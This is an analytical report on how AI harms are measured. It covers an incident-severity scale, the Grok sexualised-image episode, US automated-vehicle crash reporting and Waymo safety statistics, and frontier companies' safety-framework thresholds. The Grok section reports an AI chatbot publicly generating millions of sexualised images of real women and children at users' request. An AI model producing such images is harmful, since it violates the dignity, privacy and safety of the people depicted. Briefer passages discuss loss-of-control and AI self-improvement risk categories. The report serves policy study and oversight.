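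Adding categories would not account for harm that occurs without an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", and gives labour displacement as an example. If 5,000 firms each replace two clerks with software, 10,000 people lose their jobs, but there may be no event that an editor would record.

The tracker does have a category for environmental damage, but almost no incidents score in it. An earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reported only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible. Giudici and colleagues found that in June 2026 environmental harm still had the lowest direct, secondary and inferred severity scores of the ten categories. These low scores are weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because continuous effects such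 as energy use rarely enter the database as incidents.

Giudici and colleagues rank environmental harm first of the ten categories on two indices and suggest that the leading categories may deserve closer examination. The indices measure how unevenly the ratings fall across the five levels, and environmental harm comes first because nearly all its ratings are at level 1. Its value on the first index is 0.4612, and the formula would give 0.4619 if every rating were at level 1. The ranking could easily give the impression that environmental harm is the most severe category, but Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

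### Grok's images: what the counts measure

The sexualised images that Grok produced in early 2026 are hard to rate on the scale because each image was a small event, but there were millions of them. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and a week later it said it would block requests to the account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

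The published totals are estimates from samples. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January. The newspaper used two AI models to sort 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

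The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and estimated from this that about 3 million of 4.6 million images were sexualised. CCDH's total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes images of men and children.

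CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless gives 23,000 as a minimum. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share is about four times CCDH's, but it includes young people regardless of what they were wearing.

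The figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which reported researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of one 24-hour period. Gomez and colleagues describe this rate as the peak. The later estimates suggest it was not, since they imply averages over the whole period of about 8,300 an hour (the New York Times) and 11,400 an hour (CCDH).

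All these sources count images, and none gives the number of different people shown. The two numbers can differ greatly, because one woman may appear in many pictures and one picture may show several people, such as the "six young girls" in an example from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, a now-closed forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. That ratio may not hold for Grok, whose targets ranged from Taylor Swift to ordinary users of X.

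The counts also don't establish how many images were made without consent, though many clearly were. CCDH's criteria, as Conger and colleagues describe them, concern pose, clothing and fluids. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

### Rating one image and rating them all

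Suppose a rater scores one picture in which Grok has put a woman in a bikini against her will. Physical harm and financial loss are level 1. Toxic content is level 1 if the rater finds the picture moderately offensive and level 2 if highly offensive. Privacy might reach level 2 if a recognisable face counts as identifiable data. The picture is therefore level 2 at most under the written definitions. If raters scored three million such pictures separately, each would count as a minor or negligible incident.

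The harm can be large for the person in the picture even when the rating is low. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British MP, sought a court order in July 2026 to stop Grok from making sexualised images of her.

The episode gets a higher severity level when it is rated as a whole. Level 3 covers targeted harassment that affects thousands, under toxic content, and major violations that affect thousands, under human rights. Whether the episode reaches level 4 depends on how many people the 3 million images show, a figure nobody has published. Level 4 for human rights refers to systematic violations affecting "hundreds of thousands to millions", and level 4 for privacy starts above 1 million people. Both categories stay at 3 if the images show 50,000 people, but a literal reading could put both at 4 if they show 1.5 million.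 The highest rating in the stress test by Gomez and colleagues was level 3.

The tracker's model rates whatever the database's editors have grouped together, and they list the Grok images as a single incident, number 1329. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merges records from three incident databases, follows the same convention. It treats one continuous episode as one incident and includes later lawsuits and fines in it, so it would probably count a case such as Asato's as part of the larger incident.

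But they also told their language model to treat the same harm by different actors as separate incidents. If 100 small "nudify" apps had made the same 3 million images between them, the result could have been 100 incidents, many with lower ratings, even though the people in the pictures would have suffered just as much. A large platform therefore tends to get a higher rating than many small ones that together do as much harm. That is useful for deciding which company to investigate, but misleading as a measure of total harm.

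### Why several threes never make a four

Treating the images as one incident combines their harm within each category, but the tracker doesn't combine harm across categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses an incident's highest category rating as its overall rating. An incident rated 3 for each of toxic content, human rights, privacy and psychological harm therefore gets a 3 overall, the same as an incident with one 3 and twelve 1s. Neither appears when a user filters for severe and catastrophic incidents, which start at level 4.

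The tracker keeps the separate ratings, and an earlier view, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, showed incidents with high ratings in more than one category. That helps users find cases like Grok's, but it doesn't change their level.

Adding the ratings would not give a meaningful total, because a 3 can stand for one death or 99. The categories also overlap. One sexualised picture of a child could count as toxic content, a privacy breach, a rights violation, psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, so adding the five ratings would count much of the same harm five times. The total would also have risen when the tracker went from ten categories to 13, even though the harm itself had not changed.

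A rule that three level 3 harms count as level 4 would raise the Grok case to level 4 without adding scores. Overlapping harms could still inflate the rating unless raters had to show that the three were distinct, for example because they affected different people or required different remedies. With that condition the rule seems workable, but somebody would have to justify the choice of three.

### Pooling incidents and adjusting for vulnerable victims

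Gomez and colleagues' pooling rule could deal with the 100 small apps. It links incidents that share a technical cause, an AI capability or a context, and sets a different time limit for each kind of link. But it is hard to know where to stop pooling. If an assessor pooled every voice-cloning fraud in the world for a year, the losses might well reach level 4, but no single company or regulator could resolve the combined incident. Pooling is most convincing when one party could have prevented all the events, as xAI could with Grok.

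Their proposed adjustment for vulnerable victims is meant for cases such as a chatbot reply that is harmless to most users but dangerous to someone with psychosis. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, so they have some of the information the adjustment requires.

The new category for child sexual exploitation partly makes this adjustment for one group. It gives sexual abuse of children its own scale, but a child who suffers some other harm, such as a privacy breach, gets no adjustment. A general adjustment would cover more cases but be harder to apply. News reports often omit a victim's age or health, and AI Forensics had to rely on Google's Gemini model to judge who looked 18 or younger. Raters would also need to agree on who counts as vulnerable and how many severity levels to add. Gomez and colleagues accept that their proposal makes one such value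 judgement explicit without resolving it.

### The case for keeping categories apart

Mylius's position, that the levels are comparable only within a category, avoids most of these problems. Level 3 starts at one death or at $1 million, and a reader who compares the two would wrongly conclude that Mylius meant to value a life at $1 million. With separate ratings, a child-protection agency can sort incidents by one category and a financial regulator by another, and neither has to accept the other's priorities. The tracker supports this by letting users filter by a threshold for each category.

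This works well for searching, but it does not help an office with one budget, which has to compare unlike harms. The tracker's overall rating also compares them. A data breach that exposes identifiable information on 2 million people is level 4, and a crash that kills 99 people is level 3, so anyone who sorts by the highest rating will see the data breach first. Few people would defend that order, which is an unintended result of setting the bands for each category separately and then ranking incidents across all of them.

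Publishing quantities beside the levels would make such results easier to spot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected*, another earlier view of the tracker, did this for medium- and high-severity incidents, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1 million people harmed or exposed to risk. A user could then see that the crash killed 99 people and the breach exposed 2 million, and decide which mattered more. The number of people affected by the Grok images would still be a guess until someone counted the people in them.

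## US crash reports for automated vehicles: crashes, injuries and miles driven

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies in the United States to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects that might justify an investigation or a recall. Researchers also use them to study whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but a count of crashes is not enough for that comparison.

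### Which crashes companies must report

The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must stay attentive throughout. Companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these outcomes:

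| Outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Anyone taken to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
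| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The five-day reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news story or a lawsuit. The victim can be anyone inside or outside the automated vehicle. Late or incomplete reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

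None of the five-day triggers requires a judgment about how bad the harm was. A crash that bruises a cyclist requires the same report by the same deadline as one that kills a cyclist, and a separate field records the severity of the worst injury. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA explains that it wants a broad and objective definition of a crash so that companies make few subjective decisions about what qualifies.

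### How the 2025 changes affect the count

Under the earlier rules, as NHTSA (2021) described them, operators of automated driving systems had to file a monthly report on any crash with an injury or property damage, however small. The 2025 version added the $1,000 threshold and dropped injury from the monthly criteria, so a minor injury no longer makes a crash reportable unless someone goes to hospital or another trigger applies. Towing is no longer a trigger for crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA argues that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to give it anything to act on.

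Such a change can reduce the count even if the cars drive as before. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined older reports of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. In 528 of them, the automated vehicle did not strike the other party, and the crash was too minor for most people to report to the police. If half of those 528 had caused no more than $1,000 of damage and met no other reporting trigger, the new rule would have removed 264 crashes, reducing the total by 36%, to 472.

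The number of serious crashes also depends on how they are defined. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collected 2,450 crashes from the federal files and called a crash severe if it involved at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. The severe crashes number 1,052 if a tow of any vehicle counts, but 384 if only a tow of the other party's vehicle does. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so the higher figure partly reflects how companies recover their vehicles. Towing an automated vehicle still triggers a five-day report.

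### Why a count needs a denominator

Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes that a person might have reported to the police in 2023, and 47 in 2024. They drove about 9 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, so the rate fell by a third, from 1.75 crashes per million miles to 1.18. Crash counts leave out this change in mileage, so a reader who saw only the counts could conclude that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

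Crash rates are usually calculated per mile driven, but NHTSA does not collect mileage. It warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company may report more crashes than a rival because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. A company may also report more because its cars transmit better data. Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems sometimes never learn of a crash because private individuals own most of the cars. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage once it has opened an investigation.

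This is a reasonable answer for a defect investigator, but it leaves the public unable to compare companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, while its competitors publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles that people might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate from them. The AI Incident Database can't be used to calculate incident rates for AI in general either, though chatbot companies at least know how many users they have.

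### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues have submitted a newer study, independent of Waymo, to a journal. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same years and the same four urban areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin). It leaves out motorways, where Waymo did not drive without a human at the time.

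Crash counts for automated vehicles and human drivers were hard to compare, mainly because companies reported almost every scrape and people don't. More than half of all US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues add an estimate of these missing crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the automated total. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of sensors and the company name on the car. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered yes for 80 of the 736 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Of the 159 yes and maybe cases, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

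| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 37% (27–49%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to tell |
| Injury unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 72% (34–150%) |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |

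Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. It ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, except in Austin, where it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

The result depends heavily on removing the minor crashes. The federal files contain 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars for the period, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Even with the correct mileage, the two rates are not comparable if they use different thresholds for counting a crash.

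The result depends heavily on the judgment of Teoh and colleagues, who may have dismissed too many crashes. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64, so the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed, or 45%. They also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the files, which they found in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybe cases and 16% of the no cases.

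A deeper problem is that the companies write the descriptions. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated vehicle as the one that struck the other in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo rear-ends other vehicles 91% less often relies on the same kind of text, and on just two crashes. However, Jang's analysis of the contact data supports the finding. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

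Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which also biases the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone. Teoh and colleagues agree that this biases the statistics but add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit for the population as a whole. That benefit would shrink or disappear if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads.

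Road type may also favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against about 8% of those of human drivers. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the study could not adjust for this. Slower roads might explain some of the difference in injuries, but probably not all of it.

Some critics object to using average human driving as the benchmark because it includes drunk and distracted driving. Teoh and colleagues answer that it is legitimate to compare robotaxis with either how people actually drive or how well people could drive. They also caution that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

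Insurance claims can be used to check crash data without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Because claims and crash counts are such different units and both favor Waymo, its advantage is unlikely to come only from how researchers count crashes.

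### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo's zero in the row for deaths is weak evidence that its fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

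That chance falls below 5% only after about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 215 million miles. The table shows how many miles a fleet would need for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower than the human one, using a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive. The last column uses the 2022 national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). This rate is lower than Teoh and colleagues' rate partly because it counts deaths, while theirs counts every driver involved in a fatal crash.

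| True rate of the fleet | Miles needed if the human rate is 2.2 per 100 million | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.34 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% below human drivers | 290 million | 470 million |
| 50% below | 880 million | 1.45 billion |
| 20% below | Over 6 billion | Over 10 billion |

Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Even if its cars were 80% less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash, that distance would have given only about a 40% chance of demonstrating the difference, measured against the higher human rate. A difference in injury crashes can be shown over far fewer miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 75 injury crashes over 50 million miles, and Waymo had 14.

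Minor crashes accumulate faster than deaths, but almost every death gets reported, while the count of minor crashes depends on who reports them. Injury crashes are a sensible compromise if researchers account for empty cars, which have no occupants to injure.

### Harm without a crash

NHTSA counts an event as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The count therefore excludes cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus but the children cross unharmed. It also excludes cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, even if the patient dies because of the delay. In May 2026, NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies. It can still learn of such events from complaints and the press, and can investigate them.

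Crash rates per mile also leave out a car that stops in the middle of a street and stays there, because it adds no crashes and no miles. A fleet that stopped whenever its software could not handle a situation could therefore have a very low crash rate. This is a practical problem. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a story about Waymo suspending its service in Atlanta because its robotaxis could not handle floods.

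The reporting definitions don't fit animals well. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a Waymo car that ran over a small dog while carrying a passenger. A vulnerable road user must be a person, so hitting a dog does not trigger a five-day report. It might require a monthly report if the dog counts as property, but a stray has no owner to claim the loss. After protests over this and other animal deaths, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow autonomous cars in their communities. Waymo responded that its cars have a much lower rate of collisions that injure people, which is relevant to overall safety but does not address the complaint about animals.

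A crash count also gives no extra weight to an event that exposes a new kind of failure. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It counted as one crash, yet it helped end the company's driverless service. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video. He is right about average safety, but one such incident would hardly change an average over millions of miles.

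### Learning from reports when nobody knows the exposure

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. Jang does without mileage by comparing types of crash rather than crash rates, and so can include every company in the federal files. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But a low share can mean either that single-vehicle crashes are rare or that other crashes are common, so the method cannot show whether driverless vehicles or human drivers crash less.

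Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a method for reports that individuals make about a particular system, such as a vaccine or a lender's software. It tests whether a group appears among the reports more often than its share of users predicts. The total amount of use can remain unknown, but the group's share of it cannot. The reasoning rests on an identity:

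share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk of harm × relative readiness to report

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative readiness is the number of reports it makes per case of harm, divided by the average number. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its relative readiness is at most b, its relative risk must be at least β/b.

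Complaints can show that one group of passengers faces more risk than average, even if no crash has occurred and mileage is unknown. Suppose wheelchair users take 5% of a robotaxi company's trips but make 15% of the complaints about cars stopping in dangerous places, three times their share of trips. If they are at most twice as likely as other passengers to complain about such a stop, their risk of experiencing one is at least 1.5 times the average.

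Reports arrive one at a time, and anyone who keeps checking them will eventually see a pattern by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks. In one version, each new report increases the evidence for flagging a group if the person belongs to it and reduces the evidence if not. The test flags the group once the evidence passes a fixed threshold, which is higher when more groups are tested. In their experiments, this kept the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to at most 10%.

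The researchers tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, and β set at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, but they suggest that early case reports could have pointed to it at the time.

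A second experiment used real mortgage decisions but simulated the complaints, so the researchers could check each flagged group against the truth. They were looking for groups whose applicants were refused loans despite healthy finances. When everyone who was refused a loan complained, the test needed an average of 519 complaints at a β of 1.2, and the first group it flagged had 1.65 times the average risk. At a β of 1.8, it needed almost 10,000.

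The method's weak point is b, which has to come from outside the reports. The statistical guarantee covers over-representation among the reports, and a group can be over-represented simply because its members complain more. In one simulation, the people with the worst finances complained most, although their refusals were the easiest to justify. A faster but less strict version of the test, with β set to 1.6, then flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times the norm.

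*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a follow-up, argues that many reporting systems have had little effect because they were not designed to combine individual reports. The test gives them a way to do so, but it detects only harm that falls unevenly across groups. If all of a robotaxi service's passengers faced the same danger and were equally likely to report harm, no group would stand out, however many people were hurt.

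## Company safety frameworks: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars

Crash reports and incident databases measure harm after it has happened. The companies that build the most capable AI models also use units of harm beforehand, in the safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test a new model for. They use the number of deaths or dollars of damage a disaster could cause to help them decide whether a danger is serious enough to include.

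### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

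Hardly any incidents in the public databases come near this threshold. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, fall well short of it. On the MIT tracker's five-level scale, thousands of deaths would be level 4 and hundreds of billions of dollars in losses would be level 5.

The definition dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been planning to replace the document that contains it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching its highest thresholds. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework. The company was still applying the existing thresholds in September and does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

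### Five conditions for tracking a danger

Before each major release, OpenAI tests only for dangers in its three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To qualify, a danger must meet all five conditions in the table. The examples in the last column do not come from OpenAI.

| Condition | What it requires | A harm it would probably remove |
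|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal route from frontier AI to severe harm | A disaster that nobody can explain step by step |
| Measurable | Tests of a capability that closely tracks the potential for the harm | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, which varies by user and develops over months |
| Severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | A faulty product that kills 99 people |
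| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve without frontier AI at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost | Fraud of a type and size that criminals already managed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could put right | Job losses that build up over years and that governments could offset |

The severity condition excludes the most incidents. None of the four invented incidents from the start of this report would meet it, and neither would the millions of sexualised images that Grok made. More images would not change this, because the definition has only two units, people killed or gravely injured and money lost. Lost privacy, humiliation or an unfair election does not count on its own.

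A safety framework can exclude a severe danger because it is hard to measure. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", which it studies without the full set of thresholds and safeguards. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to doubt that a test would reveal much, but they don't affect how many people a bomb would kill. CSET's researchers made a similar choice when they recorded the harms that outsiders could verify and left psychological harm for later.

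A cheaper version of an old crime can meet the "net new" condition, since the comparison includes cost. OpenAI also compares models with the tools available in about 2021, so a danger can stay on the list even if AI has since made it common. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

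The last criterion excludes most standing conditions, the continuing harms that have no single event to begin or end them. Suppose AI cost office workers $300 billion in wages over ten years. The loss would be large enough, and perhaps plausible, measurable and new, but it would arrive slowly and governments could compensate the workers. It is reasonable to treat such a loss differently from an engineered epidemic, because a slow harm leaves time to respond after a model's release. But a feasible remedy is enough to exclude such a harm, even if governments never provide it.

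### How persuasion left the list and partly returned

In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger. The highest threshold, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. thezvi accepts that society has to respond too but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook".

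OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria of a framework focused on "a specific definition of severe harms". It did not discuss each of the five conditions, but this wording suggests that persuasion failed the severity condition. That would make sense, since a propaganda campaign may decide an election without causing deaths or measurable financial loss.

However, OpenAI seems to have been more flexible about severity with AI self-improvement, which it made a separate tracked category in the same revision. It described that risk as plausible, new and potentially irremediable, with severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict". It gave no estimate of deaths or dollars here either. One could defend the difference by arguing that losing control of an AI system might eventually kill a great many people, but a critic could argue that mass manipulation might lead to war. The figure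 in the definition does not determine which argument is more believable.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework describes tiers of increasingly dangerous models for the first three risks but not for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

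OpenAI has no tier for persuasion, so it has not said what level of persuasive ability would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, whose effect depends on who spreads the messages and how many people see them. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and the framework's other categories are meant to avoid that delay. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. This shows that a company can write such a threshold, but it is harder to establish whether its tests predict real manipulation.

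### Two bars at one company

The second document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The figures match those in California's frontier AI law, although the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the threshold OpenAI uses for its own purposes is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money than the one in the legal document. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would meet the legal document's threshold but not the company's own. The legal document gives its lower figures only as examples of what it covers, so it could also cover manipulation that kills nobody.

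OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science and reflect the company's evolving practices. When it published the legal document, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. However, the framework's higher threshold for harm covers fewer disasters than the law does. The older framework is broader in other ways, such as allowing OpenAI to require safeguards during a model's development, whereas the legal document mainly concerns released models.

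The legal document's death toll is one-fortieth of the Preparedness Framework's, but the gap matters less in practice than it appears to, because the two documents use nearly the same tests for models. In the legal document, a model reaches tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The framework's "High" threshold is almost word for word the same, and tier 3 similarly repeats its "Critical" threshold.

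### What other companies count as catastrophic

Other developers differ on whether to give a figure. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, almost the same threshold as OpenAI's. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Two other frameworks from 2025 gave no figures. Google DeepMind's referred to "severe harm". Meta's, which partly inspired OpenAI's five conditions, referred to catastrophic outcomes that would be devastating and potentially irreversible.

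According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

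A definition in words lets a company decide case by case what is bad enough to count, and outsiders cannot easily show that it decided wrongly. A number constrains the company only if somebody uses it to estimate the harm a particular model could do, even though it looks firmer than a definition in words.

### From a death toll to a test

The biological category in the Preparedness Framework shows how a figure for harm turns into a test of ability:

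1. OpenAI sets the size of harm that matters, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It describes how AI could contribute to such harm. In this case, terrorists or other non-state groups carry out biological or chemical attacks more often, using known agents.
3. It decides what a model would have to be able to do to make this more likely. The High threshold is meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic technical background, in creating a known threat.
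4. It tests the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The tests cover matters such as solving laboratory problems and ordering materials online. Automated tests have scores, fixed in advance, that suggest the model may have reached the threshold, and experts may investigate further.
5. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. Leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.
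6. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model, which could for example help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, needs them during development as well.

The framework does not use the death toll after the second step. Testers measure how well a model answers questions and uses tools, and nobody has to calculate how many people would die if OpenAI released it.

The self-improvement thresholds use units of work and time. A model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The feared harm would come later, if new dangers appeared faster than people could identify and control them.

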